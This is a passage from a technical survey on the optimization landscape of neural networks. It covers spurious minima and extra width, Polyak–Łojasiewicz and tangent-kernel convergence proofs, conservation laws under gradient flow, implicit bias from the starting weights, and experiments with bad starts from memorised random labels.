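Splitting a neuron at a spurious minimum leaves the loss unchanged but creates new directions in which the weights can move. Suppose one copy's weights move by δ and the other's by −δ. The two changes cancel for inputs that activate both copies and have no effect on inputs that activate neither. In a thin strip near the boundary where the neuron switches on, only one copy is active, and their combined output is slightly higher than before. This lowers the loss if the student's output along that boundary was too low, on a suitably weighted average, and raises it if the output was too high.

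In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) proved that splitting a suitable neuron turns any spurious minimum of this problem into a saddle point, provided that the student is no wider than the teacher and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most k. They tested teachers with 6 to 100 neurons, using 500 ordinary runs for each size. Every minimum they found met the length condition, and splitting any of its neurons produced a saddle point. The theorem covers minima inherited from the narrower network, but a wider network can also have new ones.

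Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, calculated how many extra neurons it takes to remove particular families of minima. They classified minima by which permutations of the neurons and inputs leave the weights unchanged. One extra neuron removes the most symmetric family. A less symmetric family, which singles out one teacher neuron, has minima from k = 6 teacher neurons when the student has the same width, and from k = 8 when the student has one extra neuron. Two extra neurons remove this family. These thresholds match the smallest networks in which Safran and Shamir found traps.

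The loss may curve down only slightly along the direction out of the saddle point. In the most symmetric family, the new negative eigenvalue of the Hessian is close to −0.0075 for large k. A gradient step with learning rate η = 0.1 then increases a displacement in that direction by only 0.075%, so leaving the saddle point can take thousands of steps.

### Why the loss stops being convex near global minima

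Extra neurons make spurious minima less stable, but they also remove the local convexity around global minima. Safran and colleagues proved that, at equal width, the global minima are isolated and every Hessian eigenvalue there is at least ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, so the loss is convex near each of them. With any number of extra neurons, there are points with negative curvature arbitrarily close to every global minimum at which the loss is differentiable.

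The loss ½(aw − 1)² has negative curvature at points next to its global minima. At a = w = 1, a minimum, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0, but at a = w = 1.01 they are about 2.06 and −0.02. The negative curvature arises because the minima lie on a bent curve, whereas the minima of a convex function always form a convex set. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition still holds near this curve, so gradient descent converges quickly.

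In the overparameterized ReLU problem, that condition fails as well. Suppose two student neurons together reproduce one teacher neuron, and their weights move by ε in opposite directions, perpendicular to the teacher's weights. The output changes by about ε, but only for inputs in a strip whose width is also about ε. The loss is then of order ε³ and the squared gradient is at most of order ε⁴. The ratio of the squared gradient to the loss tends to zero as ε shrinks, but the condition requires it to stay above a fixed positive number. Kassing and Kruse's convergence rate therefore does not apply here.

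Safran and colleagues studied student networks with more neurons than the teacher network they are trained to match. They showed that the loss curves upwards in most directions away from the global minimum. The exceptions are directions in which the movements of student neurons that match the same teacher neuron nearly cancel. The higher success rate of wider students therefore cannot come from a more convex loss near the solution.

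### Traps that survive extra width

Huang and colleagues examined which spurious minima remain after the student gains a neuron. They used a teacher with 17 perpendicular neurons and simulated gradient flow from 10,000 random starts. At equal width, only 13% of runs reached a global minimum. Most of the others ended at one of a few distinct loss levels, determined by how many student neurons pointed away from the teacher's.

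With 18 student neurons, 59% of runs reached a global minimum. None ended with exactly one neuron pointing the wrong way, but about 22% ended with two, three or four. The traps that remain are not simply those of the smaller network with an idle neuron added. The smallest trap Safran and Shamir found with an extra neuron also has two such neurons, both pointing away from the same teacher neuron.

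Huang and colleagues report inconsistent success rates for networks with 19 student neurons. The rate is 99.63% in their classification of minima but 77.50% for plain gradient descent in their comparison of optimizers. Both rates are far above 13%, so extra width clearly helps, but how much it helps is uncertain.

Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, proved that widening the student network does not always remove every spurious minimum. Their teacher network has two inputs and three ReLU neurons, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. For this teacher, a student with three or more neurons always has a spurious minimum. At the three-neuron minimum, the student's output is too high, on the relevant average, along one neuron's activation boundary. Splitting that neuron and moving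 the copies apart therefore raises the loss, so no number of splits creates a path to lower loss.

This result is consistent with the earlier theorem about saddle points, which does not cover this teacher because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that the traps exist but did not measure how often training reaches them, so their result does not show that wide students often fail.

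Adding a skip connection, which carries a signal past one or more layers, removes these particular traps. Here it adds a trainable linear function b·x directly to the output. ReLU can be written as ½|z| + ½z, so each neuron contributes both a bend and a linear slope. The neurons would otherwise have to match both the teacher's bends and its total slope, but b can correct the slope, so they only have to match the bends.

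Zimmermann and colleagues proved that every local minimum with non-negative output weights is global if the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive, and the teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane. They conjecture that the planar condition is unnecessary. The proof does not cover Safran and Shamir's traps, because those involve at least six perpendicular directions.

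The failure rates also depend on the teacher. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) trained students on teachers with different arrangements of neurons. Students succeeded most often when the teacher's neurons pointed in very different directions and had output weights of mixed sign, and least often when the neurons pointed in similar directions and had output weights of the same sign. Sandbrink and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which even students twice as wide as the teacher rarely matched some teachers, so adding two neurons, which worked in Safran and Shamir's experiments, does not always work.

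In many of these failures, a neuron's switching boundary moved beyond all the training inputs, leaving the neuron either inactive or linear on all of them. This trap does not arise with unlimited Gaussian data. Replacing gradient flow with Adam, an optimizer that adapts each parameter's step size, did not raise the success rate. Training the output weights faster and the hidden neurons' biases more slowly raised it, because fewer boundaries moved beyond the inputs.

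## When is gradient descent proved to reach a global minimum?

Most proofs that gradient descent reaches a global minimum analyze the loss only in a ball around the starting point. They show that within this ball the gradient is large whenever the loss is large. Gradient descent then reaches zero loss without leaving the ball, so spurious minima elsewhere do not affect the result.

### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz argument

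When the lowest possible loss is zero, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2μL(θ)

for some fixed μ > 0. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, trace it to separate publications by Polyak and Łojasiewicz in 1963. Polyak used it to prove that gradient descent converges exponentially.

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so

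dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −2μL, and therefore L(t) ≤ L(0)·exp(−2μt)

The condition also limits how far the parameters travel. The square root of the loss satisfies

d√L/dt = −‖∇L‖²/(2√L) ≤ −√(μ/2)·‖∇L‖

The parameters move at speed ‖∇L‖, so each unit of distance lowers √L by at least √(μ/2). Since √L cannot fall below zero, the whole path is no longer than

R = √(2L(0)/μ)

The condition therefore only needs to hold in a ball of radius R around the starting point. The argument proves that this ball contains a global minimum without assuming it. Because the path has finite length, the parameters converge to a single point. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that other minimizers may also exist.

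Gradient descent with small steps behaves similarly. If the curvature in the region is at most Λ and the step size η is at most 1/Λ, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ, but larger steps need a different theory.

A network's loss cannot satisfy the condition everywhere, because the condition makes every stationary point a global minimum. The network f(x) = a·w·x, trained on x = 1, y = 1, already has a saddle point at a = w = 0, where the gradient is zero and the loss is ½. Away from the origin, its squared gradient is exactly 2(a² + w²)L, so a² + w² plays the part of μ. Taking the smallest value of a² + w² over a ball gives a simple test: gradient flow is certain to reach zero loss if

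|aw − 1| < (a² + w²)/4

at the start. The point (1, 0.8) passes, since 0.2 is less than 0.41. The point (0.5, 0.5) fails, although gradient flow from there reaches the minimum (1, 1). The test is sufficient but not necessary.

Exponential convergence can still be slow. Karimi and colleagues mention Francis Bach's objection that μ may be too small for the exponential guarantee to beat the ordinary guarantee for convex functions in any reasonable number of steps. They also cite a proof that the PL condition alone does not allow the speed-up that Nesterov momentum gives on strongly convex functions, whose curvature is at least some positive constant in every direction.

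### The tangent kernel

To verify the condition for a network, researchers study how its outputs respond to its parameters. Suppose the network has one output, and let J be the N × D matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs on the N training examples. The tangent kernel is the N × N matrix

K = JJᵀ

Its entry Kᵢⱼ measures how strongly a gradient step on example j changes the output on example i. If e is the vector of errors f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ, then L = ‖e‖²/(2N) and ∇L = Jᵀe/N, so

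‖∇L‖² = eᵀKe/N² ≥ 2·(λ_min(K)/N)·L

The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel, divided by N, therefore serves as μ.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, use this link to explain why extra parameters help. With fewer parameters than examples, K always has a zero eigenvalue, so the condition fails for some choice of answers. With more parameters, K is typically singular only on a set of dimension N − 1, which for 100 examples and 1,000 parameters is a 99-dimensional set in a 1,000-dimensional space. Most points are therefore likely to satisfy the condition for some small μ, but this counting argument does not determine how small μ is.

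The kernel also sets the speed of training. Under gradient flow the errors follow

de/dt = −Ke/N

If K stays constant, the error along each of its eigenvectors shrinks at its own rate, just as on a quadratic loss. For example, suppose two training inputs are so similar that K has ones on the diagonal and 0.98 off it, which makes its eigenvalues 1.98 and 0.02. The network then learns the average of the two answers 99 times faster than their difference. With the best fixed step size, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 228 steps, compared with 7 if the off-diagonal entries are 0.5.

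A convergence proof that bounds the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the kernel K along the path also bounds the condition number k of the minimum reached at the end of training. At zero loss the Hessian is JᵀJ/N, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K/N, so when K is invertible, its condition number equals k.

To illustrate the effect of extra parameters, Liu and colleagues suppose that J has random Gaussian entries. For large matrices, the kernel's condition number is then about 9 when D = 4N and about 1.5 when D = 100N. A real network's Jacobian is not random in this way, so its kernel can be much worse conditioned.

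### Why large width keeps the kernel nearly constant

A well-conditioned kernel at the start is not enough, since the kernel changes as the parameters move. Consider a network with M hidden neurons,

f(x) = (1/√M) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x)

where each aⱼ is fixed at 1 or −1 and only the incoming weights wⱼ are trained. Its kernel has entries

K(x, x′) = (x·x′)·(1/M) Σⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x)σ′(wⱼ·x′)

At random initialization, this matrix is an average over M independent neurons, so for large M it is close to a fixed matrix that depends only on the inputs and the distribution of initial weights.

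Training then barely changes K. Moving one neuron's weights by a distance d changes the output by about d/√M, so moving all M neurons in helpful directions changes it by about d√M. Changing the output by 1 therefore requires each neuron to move only about 1/√M. If σ is smooth, each term of the average changes by a similar amount. Liu and colleagues make this precise by bounding the second derivatives of the network's output, which shrink like 1/√M for wide networks with a linear output layer. The smallest eigenvalue of K then changes by at most order 1/√M within a ball of fixed radius.

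The network now behaves almost like a linear model in its parameters, a regime known as lazy training. This depends on the factor 1/√M as well as the width. With a factor of 1/M, each neuron would have to move a distance of order 1, and the kernel could change substantially at any width.

### How wide the theorems require networks to be

Two groups extended this argument to deep networks in 2018. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved that gradient descent reaches zero training loss from a random start in networks with smooth activations. The width their theorem requires grows as N⁴ for both plain and residual networks. It also grows exponentially with depth for plain networks, but only quadratically for residual networks, which have skip connections. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu,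 Li and Song (2018) also covered ReLU and SGD, with a width polynomial in both N and the depth. They did not try to optimise the polynomial and acknowledged that it was large.

Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, give its leading term as N²⁴ and reduce it to N⁸. Du and colleagues quote N³⁰ for the same work. The table follows Zou and Gu's comparison for full-batch gradient descent and omits constants and logarithms. H is the number of hidden layers, δ is the smallest distance between two inputs, X is the matrix of inputs, and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. For Du and colleagues' deep networks, the corresponding kernel also depends on depth.

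| Result | Network | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' earlier theorem | one hidden layer, ReLU | N⁶/λ₀⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | one hidden layer, ReLU | N‖X‖⁶/λ₀⁴ |
| Du and colleagues | deep, smooth activation | 2^O(H)·N⁴/λ₀⁴ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | deep, ReLU | N²⁴H¹²/δ⁸ |
| Zou and Gu | deep, ReLU | N⁸H¹²/δ⁴ |

The exponents are not directly comparable, because λ₀ can shrink as N grows. Zou and Gu show that λ₀ is at least of order δ/N² for networks with one hidden layer. Substituting that bound turns N⁶/λ₀⁴ into N¹⁴/δ⁴, so their N⁸ is an improvement even for these networks.

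Part of the reduction came from a sharper bound on the length of gradient descent's path. With a shorter path, the kernel only has to stay stable in a smaller ball, which requires less width. Zou and Gu also proved a larger lower bound on the gradient, which cuts the number of steps from order N⁶ to order N².

These widths are far larger than those used in practice. For 1,000 examples, N²⁴ is 10⁷² and N⁸ is 10²⁴, not counting the other factors. The theorems show that these widths are sufficient but don't imply that narrower networks fail, and much of the size comes from worst-case bounds in the proofs.

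### Reaching zero loss without extreme width

Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, applies the ball argument to networks of any fixed width and depth. The criterion is that, for some radius r around the start θ₀,

4L(θ₀) < r²α

where α is the smallest ratio ‖∇L‖²/L in the ball. Since α = 2μ, this is the requirement that r exceed the path length R derived above. Chatterjee satisfies it by choosing the starting weights instead of widening the network:

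- The first layer's weights and all biases start at zero.
- The weights between hidden layers start positive.
- The output weights start positive and sufficiently large.

If the activation functions map zero to zero, the network outputs zero at this initialization, so the initial loss does not depend on the output weights. But larger output weights raise the kernel's smallest eigenvalue by making every output more sensitive to the first layer, and positive weights prevent these sensitivities from cancelling. Large enough output weights therefore always satisfy the criterion.

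In the network f(x) = a·w·x, the corresponding starting point has w = 0 and a large value of a. The test above requires a > 2, so the starting point (10, 0) passes, and it leads to the sharp minimum near (10, 0.1) described earlier. The large weight that guarantees gradient descent will reach a global minimum also makes that minimum sharp, so gradient descent must take small steps. Chatterjee's bound on the step size likewise depends on the starting output weights.

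The theorem also requires smooth, strictly increasing activations and linearly independent inputs, so there must be at least as many input dimensions as examples. The CIFAR-10 image data set does not qualify, because it has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 numbers per image. When the inputs are linearly independent, a single hidden neuron can fit the data, so Chatterjee's theorem avoids requiring extreme width by assuming an easier fitting problem. In small experiments, networks with the special start trained substantially faster than networks of the same width with standard random starts.

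Other recent theorems cover more realistic networks but prove less. Wang's result, introduced earlier, requires only one layer to be wider than the number of examples times the data dimension. It replaces the constant μ with a value μₛ that is positive at every step s but may shrink towards zero, so the loss may not reach zero. For example, if successive steps cut the loss by 1/4 of its current value, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, it would never fall below half its starting value. Wang therefore proves convergence to a neighbourhood of a stationary point.

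*Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) places no conditions on width, depth, data or starting point. It assumes smooth activations and adapts the step size to the current loss and the size of the weights. For a network with ℓ layers, it proves that the smallest squared gradient norm over T steps falls at least as fast as T^(−1/ℓ), up to a constant. With three layers, making this bound ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many steps. The result does not prove that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, because the gradient may also vanish at a spurious minimum or only as the weights grow without limit.

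Stronger guarantees are possible for networks without activations, which can represent only linear functions. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) proves that training two-layer linear networks converges exponentially if the starting weights satisfy a positivity condition and the steps are small enough. For nonlinear networks, the theorems discussed here guarantee zero loss only under restrictive conditions. Those that cover ordinary networks guarantee only that the gradient goes to zero.

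### Ending near the closest global minimum

The ball argument also narrows down which minimum training reaches. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent never changes the part of θ perpendicular to those inputs. It therefore ends at the global minimum closest to its starting point.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, proved an approximate version for nonlinear models. Suppose the singular values of J lie between α and β in a suitable ball around the start. Here α and β are the square roots of bounds on the kernel's eigenvalues. If J also changes little enough and the steps are small enough, gradient descent reaches a global minimum at most β/α times as far from the start as the closest one.

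The ratio β/α comes from two bounds. Let e₀ be the vector of starting errors. The outputs change by at most β per unit of movement, so every global minimum is at least ‖e₀‖/β from the starting point. By the same argument as for R, the path to the minimum that training reaches has length at most ‖e₀‖/α. If the kernel's condition number is 100, β/α can be 10, so the minimum reached might be up to ten times as far away as the closest one. Adding examples can only widen the range of singular values, which weakens the guarantee and lowers the convergence rate in the bound.

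The assumption about the ball matters. From (1, 0.8), gradient flow on ½(aw − 1)² ends almost exactly at the closest point of the curve aw = 1. From (1, −0.9), it curves around the saddle point at the origin and ends near (1.05, 0.95), which is 1.85 from the start, while the closest solution, (1.60, 0.63), is 1.64 away. No ball around this start satisfies the assumption, because any ball large enough to contain a solution also contains the origin, where J is zero.

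*Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (Fornasier, Sun and Ward, 2025) studies gradient flow with constant Gaussian noise. Under a global PL condition, the parameters quickly concentrate around the set of minimizers and then slowly spread along it, so they need not stay near the first minimum they reach.

### Close is not the same as good

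None of these theorems compares the minimum near the start with better ones elsewhere. For example, the two-pair network from earlier can start with one pair at (0.9, 0.9) and the other at (10, 0.08). The ball argument guarantees zero loss because the errors are small and both kernel eigenvalues stay well above zero. But gradient flow ends close to the minimum where k is about 50, while the minima where k = 1 are much further away.

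In very wide networks, the kernel barely changes during training, so k at the end is close to the kernel's condition number at the start. For one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and inputs of length 1, the largest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel is at most N/2. Combined with Zou and Gu's lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, this guarantees only that the condition number is at most of order N³/δ. It may be far smaller for well-separated data, but the convergence theorem does not require the data to be well separated.

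Reaching a global minimum does not guarantee good performance on new data. The theorems hold for any training answers, including random ones with no pattern to generalise. Even in linear regression, the minimum closest to the starting point can perform poorly on new inputs. In the earlier example with the rule "answer x₁", gradient descent from θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 50 changes only θ₁, so it ends at the minimum that is wrong on almost every new input.

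The kernel theorems also leave out feature learning, which is much of what makes deep learning useful. In the lazy regime, a network's features (the intermediate quantities it computes from its input) barely change during training. Mu and Klabjan cite evidence that networks trained this way perform worse than those that learn features. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point to tasks that a three-layer residual network provably learns but no kernel method can.

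The small network f(x) = a·w·x shows the same gap. The test guarantees that gradient flow from (10, 0) converges to a global minimum, and the kernel grows only from 100 to 100.02. Gradient flow from (0.5, 0.5) reaches the flattest minimum, but the test cannot guarantee this. The kernel quadruples along the way, from 0.5 to 2.

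## How much does the starting point decide?

Gradient flow is deterministic, so for a given network and data set, the starting point alone determines which minimum it reaches. The starting point can affect how sharp that minimum is, which function the network computes there, or both. In a network with two weights, it can affect only the sharpness, because the network computes the same function at every global minimum.

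### Two weights and a conserved quantity

On the loss ½(aw − 1)² of the earlier network f(x) = a·w·x, gradient flow keeps c = a² − w² constant. This follows from the equations for the two weights:

da/dt = −(aw − 1)w and dw/dt = −(aw − 1)a

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2w shows that a² and w² change at the same rate. The sharpness at a minimum is a² + w². Since (a² + w²)² = (a² − w²)² + 4a²w², and aw = 1 at a minimum,

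final sharpness = √(c² + 4)

At the starting point (3, 0.1), c is 8.99, so gradient flow ends near (3.02, 0.33) with a sharpness of about 9.2. The minimum at (1, 1) has a sharpness of 2, but gradient flow from this start cannot reach it.

Small starting weights nearly remove the problem. If both weights start between −0.5 and 0.5, |c| is at most 0.25 and the final sharpness is at most 2.02. Training starts more slowly because the gradient is small near the saddle point at the origin, but the delay is modest. The weights grow roughly as eᵗ there, so starting with weights a hundred times smaller adds only about 4.6 units of time.

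Each step of real gradient descent multiplies c by 1 − η²(aw − 1)², which is very close to 1 when the step size η is small, so c is nearly conserved. Starting from (3, 0.1) with η = 0.01, c falls by about 0.03% over the whole run. Large steps can lower it much more.

### Conservation laws in larger networks

The rescaling symmetry described earlier explains why c is conserved. Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. By the same argument, for every hidden ReLU neuron, the squared length of its incoming weights minus the squared length of its outgoing weights stays constant under gradient flow.

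Linear networks have a larger symmetry, because any invertible matrix can go between two layers if its inverse follows. They therefore obey more laws. If Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the conserved quantity as

WᵢWᵢᵀ − Wᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁

The diagonal entries of this matrix compare each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and *Keep the Momentum* (2024) lists only these as conserved in ReLU networks. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that no quantity independent of the commonly reported conserved ones stays constant for every data set. A particular data set can add other conserved quantities, such as the part of θ perpendicular to all the inputs in linear regression.

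These laws can keep a minimum sharp. If a ReLU neuron's squared outgoing weight starts 100 above the squared length of its incoming weights, the squared outgoing weight never falls below 100. At zero loss, the curvatures along the neuron's incoming weights add up to the squared outgoing weight times the average squared length of the inputs, counting inputs that don't activate the neuron as zero. The trace of the Hessian therefore stays high unless the neuron becomes inactive on most of the data.

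In the two-weight network, c and the sign of the weights completely determine the minimum. A ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons has only 1,000 such conservation laws, one per neuron, and usually has many more weights. These laws rule out some minima, but the rest of the dynamics mostly determines which minimum gradient descent reaches.

### Reaching an evenly split minimum

Many of the well-conditioned minima that Sareen and colleagues constructed consist of identical neurons, with the same incoming and outgoing weights. Gradient descent preserves this arrangement because identical neurons receive the same gradients, but it does not easily create it. Simsek and colleagues proved that under gradient flow, identical neurons stay identical, and neurons that all start different never become identical in finite time, although they may approach each other in the limit.

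*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) extends the result about identical neurons to SGD, momentum and Adam. Dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, can separate identical neurons because they then receive different gradients.

If two copies of a neuron have the same incoming weights but different outgoing weights, training moves their incoming weights apart unless the gradient on those weights is already zero. This happens because each copy's gradient is proportional to its outgoing weight. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) proves that two neurons with the same nonzero incoming weights keep them equal on every data set only if their outgoing weights are also equal.

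Starting with deliberately cloned neurons therefore guarantees an even split, but the network can then compute only what a narrower one could, and training can get stuck in the same places. Sareen and colleagues note that training will rarely start inside the set of split copies.

From an ordinary start, the initial weights can influence how much each neuron contributes to the output. In the network f(x) = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)x, let the first neuron start with both weights at 0.2 and the second with both at 0.1. Gradient flow multiplies all four weights by the same factor, so the neurons' contributions stay in the ratio 4 to 1 and end at 0.8 and 0.2. The sharpness is 2, the same as for an even split, because each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights remain equal. With an activation that lacks the rescaling symmetry, such as the sigmoid, an uneven split can worsen the curvature.

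Gradient noise can also make neurons more alike. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports that the neurons in a two-neuron network became identical as it trained on noisy labels.

### The size of the starting weights can change the function

The starting point can also decide between minima that compute different functions. In diagonal linear networks, this effect can be calculated exactly. Such a network computes β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, but training adjusts each coefficient only through products of weights. In one common version, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². If every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α, the network initially outputs zero whatever α is.

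Take two inputs and a single training example, (1, 2) with answer 2. Every solution satisfies β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. Gradient flow gives

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(s·xᵢ)

where s grows from zero until the network fits the example. Solving for s gives a different function for each starting size:

| Starting weight α | β₁ | β₂ | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
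| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

With large α, s stays small and sinh is nearly linear, so the coefficients grow in proportion to the inputs. They approach (0.4, 0.8), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. With small α, s must become large, and sinh grows exponentially. The coefficient of the larger input then becomes much larger than the other, and the result approaches (0, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Such solutions tend to be sparse, meaning that most coefficients are close to zero. Sparsity improves predictions on new data if the true rule depends on few inputs, but can worsen them if it depends on many.

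Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extended this theory from gradient flow to real steps, for any number of layers. In the simplest two-layer case, where βᵢ = uᵢ², the network ends at the non-negative solution that minimises

Σᵢ βᵢ(log(βᵢ/bᵢ) − 1)

Under gradient flow, bᵢ is the starting value of βᵢ. A small bᵢ puts a large weight, log(1/bᵢ), on βᵢ, which is why small starting values favour a small total. Unequal starting values give the coefficients unequal weights, which can change which inputs the network relies on most. With more than two layers, the weight grows as a power of 1/bᵢ instead of logarithmically.

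For gradient descent and SGD, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut proved that the same formula holds with a slightly different b. In the two-layer case, bᵢ becomes the starting value multiplied by exp(δᵢ). Each δᵢ is negative or zero, so taking finite steps has the same effect as starting from smaller values, although the factor is not the same for every coefficient. For gradient descent, the length of the vector δ is at most proportional to the largest step size. An earlier result for these networks applied only to exponentially small steps. Because δ depends on the whole path of training, the theorem describes the endpoint but doesn't give a way to calculate it in advance.

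ReLU networks can approximately follow a similar rule. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied one ReLU neuron, and a pair of neurons with opposite output signs, on random inputs of very high dimension. Starting from small weights for which every example activated every neuron, gradient descent reached a global minimum close to, but not the same as, the one with the smallest weights.

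For the single neuron, the difference arises at the first step, which pushes the weighted sum below zero on the examples with negative answers. ReLU then returns zero and the gradient from these examples vanishes, so later steps never correct what the first step added. The resulting gap is of order √(n/Λ), where n is the number of examples and Λ is the total variance of the inputs. The gap shrinks as the dimension grows, but under these conditions the smallest-weight solution has a length of the same order, so the gap need not shrink relative to that solution.

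Without the requirement that every example starts active, gradient descent can fail to reach a global minimum. A single neuron trained on x = 1, y = 1 from w = −1 outputs zero and has zero gradient, so its weight never changes. In simulations by Lai and colleagues, examples with positive answers that started inactive stayed inactive, and gradient descent ended at a spurious minimum.

### Starting from memorised random labels

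In image classifiers, a badly chosen starting point can lead gradient descent to a global minimum that performs poorly on new images. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) constructed such starting points in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained the network until it had memorised these labels. They then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with the true labels.

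ResNet18, an 18-layer network with skip connections, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 whether it started from random weights or from weights first trained to fit randomly labelled copies of the training images. With plain SGD, its test accuracy was 84.8% from random weights and 56.0% from the pretrained ones. Test accuracy varied by only about 0.2 percentage points across the five runs from random weights, so the choice of random start mattered little. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four architectures and four data sets, with test accuracy falling by up to 40 points on CIFAR-100. The drop was larger when they added more randomly labelled copies.

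They also measured how far the weights moved, as a fraction of the length of the final weight vector. From a random start, ResNet18 moved 0.95 to fit the true labels and 0.87 to fit the random ones, so the solutions that memorised random labels were no farther away. From the memorised start, plain SGD moved only 0.21 before it fitted the true labels, so it ended at a bad solution close to where it began.

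The usual additions to SGD removed the effect. These include data augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped and flipped images, and a weight penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The table gives ResNet18's average test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Memorised start |
|---|---|---|
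| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Weight penalty and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With all three additions, the distance from the memorised start rose from 0.21 to 12.4. This exaggerates the difference, because Liu and colleagues divide by the length of the final weights, which the weight penalty shrinks. A value of 12.4 is possible only if the starting weights were at least 11.4 times as long as the final ones. Divided by the length of the starting weights instead, the two distances are about 0.2 and 1, still a fivefold difference.

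Liu and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to regularization, which penalises complicated solutions even far from a minimum. Momentum does not fit this explanation well, because it penalises nothing yet almost closes the gap by itself. At their setting of 0.9, momentum eventually makes each step ten times as long under a steady gradient, so it may work here partly by increasing the step size. Liu and colleagues used only standard step-size schedules and acknowledge that unusual ones might also let plain SGD recover from a bad start.

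The experiment shows that plain SGD can reach global minima that generalise badly. It does not show whether those minima are sharp or badly conditioned, because Liu and colleagues did not measure the Hessian.

### Later tests of bad starts

Several later experiments reproduced the damage. In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024), a two-layer network of width 1,000 trained first on random labels and then, for 200 epochs (passes through the data), on 20,000 correctly labelled handwritten digits. Its error on new digits increased with the length of the random-label phase. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports that even when only some of the labels in the first phase were wrong, later test accuracy was lower, while training accuracy stayed near perfect. Test accuracy fell substantially for a deep image network on Tiny ImageNet and much less for a simple network on handwritten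 digits.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) repeated the test with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it. Plain SGD again did worse from the random-label start, but regularization still brought both starts to nearly the same test accuracy.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that networks first trained on random labels could then learn a separate set of images faster than fresh networks, even after allowing for the changed size of the weights. Training on random labels had aligned the weights with the main directions of variation in the images, although specialisation in the later layers could hide the benefit. Faster training is compatible with the lower test accuracy that Liu and colleagues found, since the two experiments measured different things.

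Minibatch noise cannot move a network that starts exactly at a bad global minimum with zero loss on every example, because every minibatch gradient there is zero. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, contrast this with SGD that adds fresh random noise to the labels at each step, which can leave such a point.

### How quickly training forgets its start

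Regularization also weakens the conservation laws. In the two-weight network, adding ½λ(a² + w²) to the loss makes c decay as exp(−2λt), so the starting point matters less over time. To test whether something similar happens in larger networks, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from random starts of 25 different sizes and compared the final test accuracies.

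With plain SGD, a step size that started at 0.001 and batches of 128 images, every group of runs exceeded 99.5% training accuracy, but average test accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed this spread of 26.5 points, so neither fitting the training data nor training for longer removed the effect of the starting weights.

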